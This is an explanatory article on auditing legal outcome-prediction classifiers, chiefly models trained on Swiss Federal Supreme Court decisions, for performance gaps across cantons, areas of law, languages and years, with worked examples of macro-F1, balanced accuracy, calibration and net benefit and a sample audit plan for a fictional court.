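# Auditing legal outcome-prediction classifiers for uneven performance across regions, areas of law and time

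## How outcome-prediction classifiers work and what an average score hides

An outcome-prediction classifier is a model that reads the text of a court case and assigns it an outcome, such as approval or dismissal of an appeal. Computer scientists call the task legal judgment prediction and have built such models for the European Court of Human Rights, the US Supreme Court, Chinese criminal courts and many others. They usually report performance as one score over all the test cases. To audit a classifier for uneven performance, an auditor groups the cases by a recorded attribute, such as region, area of law or year, and compares the model's scores across the groups.

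Outcome-prediction classifiers work like other text classifiers. Developers collect past decisions and label each one with what the court decided. During training, they run the texts through the model and adjust its internal weights so that its outputs match the labels more often. They then run the model on decisions they kept out of training and count how often it agrees with the court. This measures only agreement, so if the court got a case wrong, the same wrong answer from the model counts as correct.

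### Forecasting a pending case and classifying a decided one

Lawyers use "prediction" for judgments that have not yet been made, but in machine learning the word also covers labelling a text whose outcome is already recorded, and most work on court decisions does this. Medvedeva and McBride (2023), in *Legal Judgment Prediction*, reviewed 171 papers published since 2014 and found only 12 whose input would clearly have been available before the judgment. Most of the others took the facts of the case from the judgment itself. *From Arraignment to Resolution* (2026), which models the successive steps of a court case, finds that researchers still typically predict the final outcome.

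Facts taken from a judgment are a problem because they differ from what the parties first said. The parties dispute each other's accounts, and witnesses at a hearing may depart from their earlier statements. The court settles on a version and keeps the parts that bear on the legal rules it means to apply. Whoever writes that version often knows how the case ends, and the wording can reveal the outcome. Medvedeva and McBride cite an experiment on the European Court of Human Rights in which the best model had an F1 score (defined below, with a maximum of 1) of 0.92 on facts from final judgments and 0.64 on facts that the court had published soon after receiving the application. Missing information may explain some of that drop, since early documents can also lack details that legitimately went into the judgment, as Watson, Ribeiro de Faria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shortcut Learning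 in Legal Judgment Prediction*.

Watson and colleagues tried to measure the giveaways directly, on 33,158 claims from the UK Employment Tribunal that ended in a win, a loss or something else. Their main test model weighs 5,000 three-word phrases. They used DeepSeek, a large language model, to pick out 200 that seemed to disclose the result, such as "claimant failed to". A classifier using only those 200 phrases scored 56.07 on macro-F1 (also defined below, here out of 100), compared with 62.27 for the model using all 5,000. But when they retrained the model without the 200 phrases, the score fell only to 61.62.

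Watson and colleagues take the second result as a sign that useful information remains once the shortcuts are removed. That may be right, but the list of shortcuts was rough, and some probably stayed in. Two legal reviewers who checked a sample of 30 phrases agreed with each other on 73% of them, and one of the two, a law professor, agreed with DeepSeek on 53%. This matters for an audit because judgments in one area of law may contain more phrases that reveal the outcome than judgments in another. The classifier would then look better in the area with more of these phrases, but it would lose that advantage on pending cases.

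### The Swiss dataset

Much of the detailed evidence on uneven performance comes from Switzerland. *Swiss-Judgment-Prediction* (Niklaus, Chalkidis and Stürmer, 2021) released 85,268 decisions of the Swiss Federal Supreme Court from 2000 to 2020, with 49,882 in German, 31,094 in French and 4,292 in Italian. Switzerland's 26 cantons, its member states, each have their own courts. A case usually starts in a cantonal court and can be appealed, often through a second cantonal court, to the Federal Supreme Court, which also hears appeals from lower federal courts. The dataset records the year and area of law of each decision and, where it could be identified from the text, the canton of origin, which makes the dataset suitable for auditing performance by group.

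A Swiss decision has four parts: an introduction naming the judges and the parties, the facts, the considerations (the legal reasoning) and the rulings. Niklaus and colleagues gave their models only the facts. Court clerks had told them that the considerations take about 85% of the time spent drafting a decision, or about half in penal law, so a model that needed the considerations could make a prediction only after most of the work was done. They concede in a footnote that clerks draft the facts together with the considerations and often word the facts to support the reasoning. The models therefore classify cases that have already been decided, using the facts as a proxy for what a court or a lawyer would know earlier.

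The facts reveal much less about the outcome than the reasoning does. *One Law, Many Languages* (Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues, 2023) presents a larger successor dataset of 329,000 cantonal and federal decisions and reports results for a range of models trained separately on the facts and on the considerations, which contain the court's reasoning. The best macro-F1 was 65.4 from the facts and 87.1 from the considerations.

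The court's decisions originally carried six labels: approval, partial approval, dismissal, partial dismissal, "inadmissible" (the appeal has a formal defect or the court has no power to hear it) and "write off" (the case has become pointless, for instance because the parties settled). Niklaus and colleagues reduced these to approval and dismissal. They considered only the main request in each appeal, counted partial outcomes as full ones and dropped decisions that mixed approval with dismissal. They also dropped inadmissible and written-off cases, because the facts do not contain the formal reasons for those outcomes. This reduced the collection from about 141,600 decisions to 85,268, of which more than three quarters were dismissals.

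Leaving out inadmissible appeals makes the task cleaner but less realistic. Someone about to file an appeal does not know whether the court will find it admissible, and the classifier was trained without any appeals that failed on that ground. The court approved 22.5% of the cases in the dataset. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court's *Geschäftsberichte der eidgenössischen Gerichte* (2026), a press release on the federal courts' annual reports, gives approval rates of 10.5% for all appeals in 2025 and 12.5% for 2024. The dataset covers different years, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but excluding inadmissible appeals is bound to raise the dataset's rate.

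Niklaus and colleagues split the cases by date, which matches real use, where a model trained on past cases has to predict later ones. They trained on 59,703 decisions from 2000 to 2014, used 8,208 from 2015 and 2016 for validation (deciding when to stop training) and tested on 17,357 from 2017 to 2020.

### Accuracy, recall, F1 and macro-F1

All the usual scores come from a table called a confusion matrix, which compares the court's decisions with the model's predictions. The one below uses invented numbers for 100 appeals, with an approval rate close to that of the Swiss test cases.

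| | Model: approval | Model: dismissal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Court: approval** | 13 | 7 | 20 |
| **Court: dismissal** | 16 | 64 | 80 |
| **Total** | 29 | 71 | 100 |

Accuracy is the share of all cases that the model predicts correctly, here 13 + 64 out of 100, or 77%. Recall is the share of cases with a given outcome that the model predicts correctly. The court approved 20 appeals and the model identified 13 of them, so recall for approvals is 65%. For dismissals it is 64 out of 80, or 80%. Precision is the share of the model's predictions of a given outcome that are correct. The model predicted 29 approvals, but the court dismissed 16 of those appeals, so precision for approvals is 13 out of 29, or 45%.

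F1 combines precision and recall into one number for each outcome:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it is low if either one is low. In the example, F1 is 53.1 for approvals and 84.8 for dismissals, on a scale of 0 to 100. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the two, 68.9. Approvals count for half of it, although they make up only a fifth of the cases.

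A rule that always predicts "dismissal" would be 80% accurate on the same 100 appeals, three percentage points better than the model. Its F1 for dismissals would be 88.9, but its F1 for approvals would be 0 because it never predicts one, so its macro-F1 would be 44.4. Nearly the same thing happened with the 9,725 German test cases, for which Niklaus and colleagues report the scores below. Their "micro-F1" is equivalent to accuracy when every case has exactly one label.

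| Method, German test cases | Accuracy | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Always dismissal | 80.3 | 44.5 |
| Random guesses in the training proportions | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| Linear model on words and phrases | 65.4 | 52.6 |
| BERT, up to 512 tokens | 74.0 | 63.7 |
| Hierarchical BERT, up to 2,048 tokens | 77.1 | 68.5 |

The rule that ignores the case has the highest accuracy. Macro-F1 ranks the methods more sensibly, but it changes with the approval rate, so comparisons between groups with different approval rates need care.

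The best model in the table, Hierarchical BERT, is built on BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. BERT takes in at most 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) at a time, and the facts of more than half of the Swiss cases are longer than that. Hierarchical BERT therefore splits the facts into up to four blocks of 512 tokens and discards anything past 2,048 tokens. The same BERT model turns each block separately into a list of numbers that represents its content. A second, smaller network processes these lists in order, forwards and backwards, and combines them into a single representation of the case, which the last layer uses to predict approval or dismissal. Because approvals are rarer than dismissals, Niklaus and colleagues trained the model on them more often than they occur in the data, to make it less likely to predict dismissal every time.

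The scores are averages over five training runs that differed only in their random starting point. German accuracy varied noticeably between runs, with a standard deviation of 3.7 points. The same design reached a macro-F1 of 70.2 in French but only 57.1 in Italian, for which it had 3,072 training decisions, compared with 35,452 for German.

### Large language models

These results are from 2021, and the models are tiny by 2026 standards. It is hard to say whether current large language models do better on the Swiss task, because nobody appears to have published a Swiss score for a model from 2025 or 2026. *LLMs4All* (2025), a review of language models across academic fields, still lists the dataset among the legal benchmarks.

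The existing scores are from 2023. Stern and colleagues gave the facts to GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2 without any training on Swiss cases. GPT-3.5 reached a macro-F1 of 51.3 and LLaMA-2 reached 40.3, far below the 65.4 of the best specially trained model. The test was not generous to the language models, since Stern and colleagues used the same prompt for all of them, did not try to improve it, and scored them on a sample of at most 1,000 validation cases.

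In a more recent study of the British tribunal claims, Watson and colleagues got a macro-F1 of 0.47 from DeepSeek with no examples in the prompt and 0.54 with five, while their best trained classifiers reached 0.623. Two specialists in employment law, working from the same summaries, managed about 0.51. So in July 2026 a small trained classifier could still beat a general language model at this task, at least a cheap one with a simple prompt. A stronger model might well close the gap, but a high score would be hard to interpret. Court decisions are public, so the model's training data may include the test cases or their outcomes, a problem known as contamination.

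### Who would use the predictions

Niklaus and colleagues suggest that lawyers could use the models to test the strengths and weaknesses of an argument, and that judges and clerks could use them to decide which cases to take first. Scholars could use them to study case law. Stern and colleagues add that an overloaded court could use them to find people in pretrial detention who are likely to be found not guilty, so that a judge can hear them sooner. Medvedeva and McBride object that such lists of users ignore what information each user has. A litigant has one side of the story and a law firm has its own submissions, so a score measured on finished judgments doesn't show how well a model would work for either of them. Medvedeva and McBride also think judges should not use such systems at all, even to compare a draft decision with the prediction.

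In 2023, outcome-prediction systems were still described as "not widely used", though known examples included a website that forecasts decisions of the European Court of Human Rights and another for Italian and Bulgarian VAT cases. Narrower tools have done better. *Promises and pitfalls of AI for legal applications* (Kapoor, Henderson and Narayanan, 2023) describes one at the US Social Security Administration that flags decisions likely to be sent back on appeal, for example because the adjudicator never addressed a medical claim. That tool needs only the benefits claim and the text of the decision, whereas a general outcome predictor rarely has everything the judge will see.

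There is no sign that the Swiss court sorts its cases by predicted outcome, though with 7,000 to 8,000 appeals a year and 40 judges it has an obvious motive to sort them by machine. The Swiss Federal Audit Office's *Use of artificial intelligence* (2026) examined two applications at the court: a check on the anonymisation of judgments, in use since 2021, and an internal chatbot called ChatTF, introduced in 2025. The audit did not set out to list every application, but Brunner (2026), the court's head of IT, gives a broader list that includes translation, summaries, search and spelling, but not outcome prediction.

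A lawyer with a public-law appeal in German would learn little from the overall macro-F1 of 68.5. That score covers both public-law appeals, where the model scored 53.7, and penal-law appeals, where it scored 82.6.

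## Deciding what to compare: cantons, areas of law and years as groups

Niklaus and colleagues got those two scores by splitting the German test cases by area of law, but many other splits were possible. Splitting the 17,357 test cases in all three languages by origin (26 cantons plus the lower federal courts), four main areas of law and four years gives 432 groups, which average about 40 cases and eight approvals each. Some of these groups will score badly by chance alone. An auditor who picks out interesting groups after looking at every score will always find a gap, so the auditor has to choose the comparisons before seeing the scores.

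### The use, the errors and the questions

When computer scientists score a system separately for each group, they call it a disaggregated evaluation. In *Designing Disaggregated Evaluations of AI Systems*, Barocas, Guo and colleagues (2021) describe the decisions involved in designing one, using face recognition as their example. They avoid the word "audit" because in other industries it means an official examination with agreed parties and duties. Such an examination also covers procedures and documents, so group comparisons would be only one part of it.

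An audit starts with the model's intended use, because that determines which error hurts whom. Suppose a court uses predictions to decide which appeals to read first. If the model predicts dismissal for an appeal that the court would approve, the appellant waits longer. If it predicts approval for a hopeless appeal, the judges lose some time. If a law firm uses the model to choose its cases, the first error means a client loses a good appeal, and the second means a client pays fees for a hopeless one. The missed approval looks like the worse error in both settings, though a client with little money might disagree. The appellant who benefits from an approval can also be a prosecutor or a tax office, and the Swiss dataset does not label who appealed.

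Barocas and colleagues separate confirmatory evaluations from exploratory ones. A confirmatory evaluation tests a hypothesis stated in advance, such as that the model finds a smaller share of the approvals in public law than in penal law, and it has to account for everything else that could produce the difference. An exploratory evaluation looks for differences worth testing later. They regard most well-known evaluations as exploratory and think that most existing datasets cannot support a confirmatory one. The Swiss results are also exploratory. A 29-point gap between public and penal law is hard to dismiss for that reason, but an odd score for one small canton is only a reason to investigate further.

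A plan should also state why the auditor expects scores to differ. Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025) show in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* that even the best possible model will usually perform differently on groups whose cases differ. Suppose the court decides similar appeals the same way, but one canton sends more appeals of a kind that is hard to predict. The model will score lower on that canton, and the gap will disappear once the auditor compares appeals of the same kind. If the same facts lead to different outcomes in different cantons, the gap can remain after that comparison, and a model given the canton as an input would predict better. The overall scores look the same in both situations, so Pfohl and colleagues want evaluators to state their causal assumptions alongside the results.

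They also warn that if cases enter the data in a way that depends on both their outcome and their group, a model that does well on the data may do badly on the cases left out. The Swiss dataset is open to this selection problem because it excludes inadmissible appeals, whose share may well differ between cantons and areas of law.

### How a case gets its canton

Group labels can be missing or wrong. Niklaus and colleagues extracted the canton from the text of each decision. One decision that they reprint concerns a ruling by the "Sozialversicherungsgericht des Kantons Basel-Stadt", the social insurance court of Basel-Stadt, so its canton is easy to identify. The extraction failed for 4,488 decisions in German (9%), 5,742 in French (18%) and 818 in Italian (19%).

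Older cases are more likely to lack a canton label. The published counts imply, by subtraction, that about 22% of the French training decisions, which date from 2000 to 2014, have no canton, compared with about 10% of the later ones. A canton that seems to send more appeals after 2014 may therefore only have more of its cases labelled.

*FairLex* (Chalkidis, Pasini and colleagues, 2022), a benchmark of four legal datasets including the Swiss one, kept cases with unidentified attributes in the training data but left them out of the group scores. This is harmless if the unlabelled cases resemble the rest. A more careful auditor would score "unknown" as a separate group, because a very different score there would mean that the canton scores come from an unusual selection of cases. The auditor would also check a sample of labels by hand, since an extraction rule can pick up the wrong canton.

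Labels for personal attributes are less reliable. Chalkidis and colleagues inferred applicants' gender in European Court of Human Rights cases from pronouns and words such as "husband", but could not assign one in 3,306 of 9,000 training cases. Barocas and colleagues point out that inferred labels can be inaccurate and that imposing them on people raises ethical questions. The canton of origin, by contrast, is recorded, and an auditor working with the court could take it from the court's files.

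### Areas of law and the merger of two courts

Niklaus and colleagues took the area of law from the chamber that heard the case. The following counts exclude 398 decisions labelled "other".

| Area of law | German | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public law | 12,182 (24%) | 8,514 (27%) | 1,583 (37%) |
| Penal law | 10,942 (22%) | 8,039 (26%) | 692 (16%) |
| Social law | 10,742 (22%) | 4,048 (13%) | 673 (16%) |
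| Civil law | 8,208 (16%) | 7,348 (24%) | 763 (18%) |
| Insurance law | 7,625 (15%) | 2,950 (9%) | 561 (13%) |

The German test set contains no insurance-law cases, and the other test sets appear to have none either. Chalkidis and colleagues give training counts for the other four areas, which leaves 11,531 training decisions outside those areas. The whole dataset has 11,534 decisions labelled "insurance law" or "other", and the three extra decisions match the three "other" cases in the German test set. Every insurance-law case therefore seems to be in the training set, which covers 2000 to 2014.

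The likely reason is that a 2007 reform merged Switzerland's separate Federal Insurance Court in Lucerne into the Federal Supreme Court (legalanthology.ch, *The Concentration of Judicial Powers at the Swiss Federal Supreme Court*). The Federal Supreme Court's brochure, *Bundesgericht* (2025), says the old court's work passed to two divisions then known as the "social law" divisions. If "insurance law" marks the old court's decisions and "social law" those of its successors, the insurance label would stop around 2007, and a test set starting in 2017 would contain no insurance-law decisions. Niklaus and colleagues do not give this explanation, but the dates of the insurance-law decisions would show whether it is correct.

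Chalkidis and colleagues count 9,727 social-law cases in the training data, the fewest of the four areas, and 15,173 public-law cases, the most. They observe that the best-represented area has the worst score. Merging the insurance-law and social-law labels would give social law about 20,900 cases, making it the largest area by far.

The court's divisions have changed again since the dataset ends. From January 2023, an amendment to the court's rules (Bundesgericht, 2023) turned the social law divisions into the Third and Fourth Public Law Divisions and gave tax cases to the Third. Labelling cases by division name would now put disability insurance under public law, while using the old mapping of divisions to areas would put tax under social law. In July 2023 the number of divisions rose from seven to eight, as the federal judge Kneubühler (2023) told students in *Besonderheiten der Beschwerde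 in öffentlich-rechtlichen Angelegenheiten und der Verfassungsbeschwerde*. The judgment's subject line is probably a safer source for the label because it doesn't depend on the division's name. In the Basel decision it reads "Invalidenversicherung" (disability insurance).

Published counts also need checking. The German results by area list 661 social-law test cases, which leaves the total across areas 2,000 short. The 661 is almost certainly a misprint for 2,661. With that figure, the areas add up to 9,725 cases, and their approval rates imply 1,915 approvals, exactly the number reported for the German test set.

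### Twenty-six cantons or eight regions

Zürich accounts for 12,749 of the German-language decisions and Appenzell Outer-Rhodes for 73. If those 73 are spread evenly over the years, about 14 are in the test set and perhaps three of those are approvals, so changing the prediction for one approval would move recall for approvals by 33 percentage points. Larger groups can also have few approvals to test on. French-language cases from Berne have the lowest macro-F1 of the French-speaking origins, 59.2. Niklaus and colleagues list 332 cases beside that score, but those are training cases. The published totals leave at most 137 cases for testing, and at an approval rate of 9.5%, at most 13 of those would be approvals.

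A later paper, *An Empirical Study on Cross-X Transfer for Legal Judgment Prediction* (Niklaus, Stürmer and Chalkidis, 2022), pools the cantons into seven geographical regions and uses an eighth group, "Federation", for cases from the lower federal courts. The smallest of the eight still has about 1,300 training cases, so its score depends less on a few predictions.

Pooling cantons into regions also hides differences between them. The best French model of 2021 scored 71.8 on Geneva, 71.1 on Vaud and 64.0 on Valais, the three cantons that usually make up the Région lémanique. Chalkidis and colleagues, using a different model, report 71.3 for the region as a whole. Valais supplies only about an eighth of the region's cases, so a weakness there barely affects the regional score.

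The basis for pooling also matters. For the European Court of Human Rights, Chalkidis and colleagues pooled 47 states into two groups, Central and Eastern Europe and the rest, and explain that this split mainly reflects the uneven distribution of violations. Groups formed this way will differ in their outcome rates, which can change the scores even if the model distinguishes the cases equally well in both. Language, geography or a shared appeal court would be a better basis, if the auditor fixes the groups in advance.

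Instead of pooling groups, an auditor can estimate the performance of all of them with one statistical model. *A structured regression approach for evaluating model performance across intersectional subgroups* (2024) does this, and its experiments gave reliable estimates even for groups with fewer than 25 cases. Broadly, such a regression can use what a small group has in common with larger ones, such as its language or area of law. However, it has to assume how those attributes combine, and if Appenzell differs in a way that no other canton does, 14 cases are unlikely to reveal it.

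### Overlapping groups

The court usually writes its judgment in the language of the ruling under appeal, according to Bundesgericht, so language largely follows canton. Of the 3,470 Italian decisions with a known origin, 3,302 (95%) come from Ticino, 85 from Grisons and 83 from federal courts. A low score for Ticino is therefore nearly the same finding as a low score for Italian, and an auditor cannot tell from the Swiss data whether the language or the canton is responsible. Language is easier to separate from canton for German and French, because an auditor can compare the two languages within Berne, Fribourg or Valais, which send cases in both.

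Area of law overlaps with both language and region. Public law, where the model does worst, makes up 37% of the decisions in Italian and 24% of those in German. Chalkidis and colleagues report that it makes up about 27% of the cases from Eastern Switzerland and 42% of those from the federal courts. A group with a lot of public law will tend to score lower for that reason alone.

Barocas and colleagues describe three ways of dealing with such a factor. An auditor can test on cases that mirror the court's real caseload, which is fairly easy but can leave it unclear whether the canton or the area of law is behind a gap. The auditor can also hold the factor constant, for example by comparing cantons on penal-law cases only, which misses any gap that appears only in other areas. Or the auditor can score every combination, which needs far more data. Chalkidis and colleagues did this for some pairs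 of attributes:

| Macro-F1 | Public law | Penal law | All areas |
|---|---|---|---|
| French | 57.4 | 82.4 | 70.6 |
| Italian | 56.2 | 69.4 | 65.2 |

The gap is about five points overall, but one point in public law and 13 in penal law. The relevant group for a defence lawyer in Lugano is Italian-language penal-law decisions, and the dataset has only 692 of them. About a fifth would be test cases, with perhaps 25 approvals, so the 13-point gap is a rough figure. It makes sense to name a few such combinations in advance and treat the others as exploratory.

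### Calendar years or changes in the law

Calendar years are the default, and they work for testing whether a model gets worse with age. To test whether a new law lowers the model's performance, an auditor should divide the decisions at the date of the change. The obvious Swiss date is 1 January 2011, when two federal codes replaced the cantons' own codes of civil and criminal procedure. The dataset's standard split cannot show the effect, because the training period runs to 2014. An auditor could instead train on decisions up to 2008 and compare the scores for 2009–2010 with those for 2011–2012. Public-law and social-law appeals would serve as a check, because if their scores fell just as much, the codes would be an unlikely cause.

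The auditor also has to decide which date to sort cases by. In the Basel case, the Federal Supreme Court ruled on 21 September 2017 on a decision of 10 June. In early 2011 it was still hearing appeals against rulings made in 2010 under the old codes. Sorting cases by the date of the lower court's ruling avoids most of this mixing of old and new codes. The same timeline should include dates when only the labels changed, such as the renaming of the divisions in 2023, so that nobody mistakes them for a change in the law or the model.

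### An audit plan for a fictional court

Arvenia is an invented country with 14 provinces and two official languages. Its Supreme Court decides 2,400 appeals a year and approves a fifth of them. The court's registry is considering using a classifier, and the auditor signs this plan before seeing any scores.

| Item | Decision |
|---|---|
| Use | Judges would read first the appeals that the classifier expects to succeed. |
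| Input | The appeal and the lower court's ruling, as filed. No text from finished judgments. |
| Worst error | Predicting dismissal for an appeal that the court approves. The appellant waits months longer. |
| Main measure | Share of approvals that the model finds, reported with the share of dismissals. |
| Data | Training on 2014–2022, testing on all 7,200 appeals from 2023–2025, including inadmissible ones. |
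| Confirmatory comparisons | (1) Administrative against criminal appeals. (2) Minority-language against majority-language appeals, within each area of law. (3) Administrative appeals before and after the new procedure act of 1 January 2024. |
| Exploratory comparisons | Single provinces, and provinces by area of law. The auditor tests any gap found here again on the 2026 appeals. |
| Expected causes | Different case mix and less training text in the minority language. |
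| Labels | Province from the registry's file, area from the statute in dispute, date from the lower court's ruling. Two clerks check 200 cases. "Unknown" counts as a group. |
| Small groups | Provinces with fewer than 50 approvals in the test set join a neighbour with the same language, from a list attached to the plan. A sample-size calculation may raise the 50. |
| Changes | The auditor dates and explains every change, and moves any comparison added after scoring to the exploratory list. |

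## Choosing a performance measure that can be compared between groups

The Arvenian plan uses the share of approvals that the model correctly predicts as its main measure. Most published results use macro-F1, which can differ between two groups even when the model makes errors at the same rates in both.

### How macro-F1 changes with the approval rate

In an invented example, cantons A and B each have 1,000 appeals. The court approves 30% of the appeals from A and 10% of those from B. In both cantons, the classifier correctly predicts 60% of the approvals and wrongly predicts approval for 20% of the dismissals.

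| | Canton A | Canton B |
|---|---|---|
| Court approves / dismisses | 300 / 700 | 100 / 900 |
| Approvals found / missed | 180 / 120 | 60 / 40 |
| Dismissals predicted correctly / wrongly | 560 / 140 | 720 / 180 |
| Precision for approvals | 56.3% | 25.0% |
| F1 for approvals | 58.1 | 35.3 |
| F1 for dismissals | 81.2 | 86.7 |
| **Macro-F1** | **69.6** | **61.0** |
| Accuracy | 74% | 78% |
| **Balanced accuracy** | **70%** | **70%** |

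The classifier scores nearly nine points lower in canton B on macro-F1 but four points higher there on accuracy. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of approvals and the share of dismissals it predicts correctly, is the same in both cantons.

Precision causes the drop in macro-F1. Canton B has fewer approvals to find and more dismissals to get wrong, so its 60 correct predictions of approval come with 180 false ones. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, gives a formula for F1 that makes this easy to see:

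F1 for an outcome = 2 × correct predictions of it / (times the model predicts it + times the court decides it)

For approvals in canton B, that is 120 / (240 + 100), or 35.3%. The 240 includes errors made on dismissals, so it rises with the number of dismissals. *Balanced Accuracy* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models that judge other models' output, warns that when one class is rare, a few errors on the common class can drastically change macro-F1.

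With the same error rates and an approval rate of 5%, macro-F1 would be 55.0, about 15 points below canton A. Differences in approval rate could therefore explain much of a small gap, but they are unlikely to explain all of the 26.5 points that Chalkidis and colleagues report between Swiss public law and penal law across all three languages. A lower approval rate can also raise macro-F1. A rule that always predicts dismissal scores 41.2 in canton A and 47.4 in canton B.

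An auditor who has to report macro-F1 can first weight the cases so that every group has the same approval rate. Opitz calls this prevalence calibration. With approvals and dismissals weighted equally, both cantons score 69.7.

The auditor should also check which macro-F1 a paper means. Some researchers average precision and recall over the outcomes, then combine the two averages, which gives 69.6 for canton A but 64.5 for canton B. Opitz examined 42 overview papers for language-processing competitions and found that fewer than a quarter printed a formula for their measure.

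### Recall and error rates

Balanced accuracy is the chance that the model correctly predicts a randomly drawn case when a coin toss decides which of the two outcomes the case is drawn from. Any rule that ignores the case scores 50% in every group.

Balanced accuracy can still hide a difference that matters. Suppose a model finds 60% of approvals and 80% of dismissals in one canton, and 80% of approvals and 60% of dismissals in another. Its balanced accuracy is 70% in both, but appellants with a good case are twice as likely to be wrongly predicted to lose in the first. With only two outcomes, there is little reason not to report the recall for each, as Opitz recommends for tasks with few classes. The two recalls can also be used to estimate how reliable predictions would be at a different approval rate. If the first canton's recalls held in a canton with 5% approvals, only about 14% of the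 predicted approvals there would be correct.

Error rates won't always be equal across groups, however. Pfohl and colleagues show that a model without access to the group label is guaranteed equal error rates only if approved cases look alike across the groups and dismissed cases do too, so that only their proportions differ. If canton B also sends more borderline appeals, recall will differ as well. Balanced accuracy removes the arithmetical effect of the approval rate, but not the effect of differences in how hard the cases are.

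Two error rates give the same information. The false-dismissal rate is the share of the court's approvals for which the model predicts dismissal, 40% in both cantons. The false-approval rate is the share of the court's dismissals for which the model predicts approval, 20% in both. An audit should state the denominator, because a client who receives a prediction of approval needs to know the share of *predicted* approvals that are wrong, which is 44% in canton A and 75% in canton B.

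Some audits compare how often the model predicts each outcome. *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification* (El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag, 2026) reports the difference between groups in these prediction rates for European Court of Human Rights cases, alongside the difference in error rates, because one can occur without the other. Here, the classifier predicts approval for 32% of appeals from canton A and 24% from canton B, but its error rates are the same for both. A difference in prediction rates isn't a performance gap, because it may reflect a difference in what the court decided.

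### Ranking and calibration

Most classifiers produce a score between 0 and 1 and predict approval when it is above some cut-off. Measures based on the yes/no predictions depend on the cut-off, whereas ranking measures use only the order of the scores. The standard ranking measure is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the chance that a randomly chosen approved appeal has a higher score than a randomly chosen dismissed one. It is 0.5 for random scores and 1 for a perfect ranking, and it does not depend on the approval rate.

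AUROC calculated within each canton suits a court that sorts each canton's appeals separately, but it can miss a disparity when a court uses a single reading list for all cantons. If the model halved every score from canton B, the AUROC within that canton would stay the same, but its appeals would move down the list. For a court with a single list, the auditor should compare how many of each canton's approved appeals appear near the top.

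The area under the precision-recall curve, a related measure, is a poor choice for comparing groups because precision depends on the approval rate. Random scores get about 0.30 in canton A and 0.10 in canton B. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) proves that choosing models by this measure favours groups with higher base rates when the rates are far enough apart, and advises against doing so where fairness between groups matters.

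A model is calibrated if the court approves about 30% of the appeals that the model gives a 30% chance of approval, and likewise at every other level. To check this, an auditor sorts a group's appeals into bands by score and plots the share approved in each band against the average score. The expected calibration error, a widely used summary, is the average absolute difference between these two values across the bands, weighted by the number of cases in each. *KAISEN* (Roy, Girmachew and Chavan, 2026), a proposed audit procedure for clinical models, calculates this error separately for each group and with two ways of drawing the bands, because the choice of bands affects the result.

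A model can rank well and still be badly calibrated. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) test a model that predicts whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its AUROC was 0.91, but there were 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied. The Swiss classifiers' raw scores, by contrast, are probably too high if read as chances of success, because Niklaus and colleagues trained the classifiers on a higher proportion of approvals than occurs in practice.

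Calibration alone isn't enough either. If 30% of appeals succeed in canton A and 10% in canton B, a model that predicts its canton's rate for every appeal is perfectly calibrated in both, but it doesn't distinguish stronger appeals from weaker ones within either canton.

A classifier's confidence can differ between groups even when its accuracy is the same. *Fairness Beyond Performance* (Santosh and Chowdhury, 2025) illustrates this with eight predictions for men and eight for women, six correct in each group. The two errors for women have much higher confidence than the two for men, so a lawyer who ignored low-confidence predictions would avoid the errors about men but act on those about women.

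Santosh and Chowdhury measure how well a classifier's confidence separates correct predictions from wrong ones. They pair every correct prediction in a group with every wrong one in that group and count how often the wrong one has the higher confidence. On the Swiss data, this happens in 25% of pairs for French and 18.5% for Italian, although macro-F1 is higher for French (71.4 against 64.1). A lawyer who relies only on confident predictions might therefore be better served in Italian than macro-F1 suggests.

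Their other measure, the area under a curve of errors against the share of cases answered, seems unsuitable for comparing groups because it appears to grow with the number of cases. For Chinese criminal cases it is 1,886.9 for men and 151.2 for women, which they interpret as poorly calibrated confidence for men. But the figure for men is 12.5 times the figure for women, and the training data contains 12.2 times as many men.

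### Choosing the cut-off

A cut-off implies a view about costs. Van Calster and colleagues point out that intervening whenever the chance is at least 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary interventions for each necessary one. They build this into a measure called net benefit, where *t* is the cut-off and *n* the number of cases:

Net benefit = true positives / *n* − (false positives / *n*) × *t* / (1 − *t*)

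Suppose a legal-aid office uses the classifier to decide which appeals a lawyer reads in full, and accepts nine wasted readings for each good appeal. In canton A, the classifier's net benefit is 0.164, but reading every appeal in full would give 0.222, so the classifier is not worth using there. In canton B, its net benefit is 0.040 and reading every appeal would give 0, so it is worth using even though its macro-F1 is lower than in canton A.

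Balanced accuracy can't show this, because it gives the two error rates equal weight regardless of how much harm each error does. Van Calster and colleagues think equal weights are almost never right in medicine, and there seems to be little reason to think they would be right for appeals.

### Why calibration and equal error rates conflict

When approval rates differ between groups, a classifier can't be calibrated in every group and also have equal error rates across them unless it predicts perfectly.

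Journalists at ProPublica found that COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending, wrongly rated Black defendants as high-risk more often than white defendants. Others replied that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. This dispute led to *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016), which proves that risk scores can meet three conditions at once only if the groups have equal base rates or prediction is perfect. The conditions are calibration within each group, equal average scores for the positive cases of each group, and equal average scores for the negative cases. The paper also proves that nearly meeting all three requires nearly equal base rates or nearly perfect prediction.

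Small numbers show the conflict. Suppose a model gives every appeal a chance of either 55% or 5% and is calibrated in both cantons.

| | Canton A | Canton B |
|---|---|---|
| Appeals given 55% (approved) | 500 (275) | 100 (55) |
| Appeals given 5% (approved) | 500 (25) | 900 (45) |
| Approval rate | 30% | 10% |
| Average score of approved appeals | 51% | 33% |
| Average score of dismissed appeals | 21% | 8% |
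| Approvals found, if 55% counts as "approval" | 92% | 55% |
| False-approval rate | 32% | 5% |

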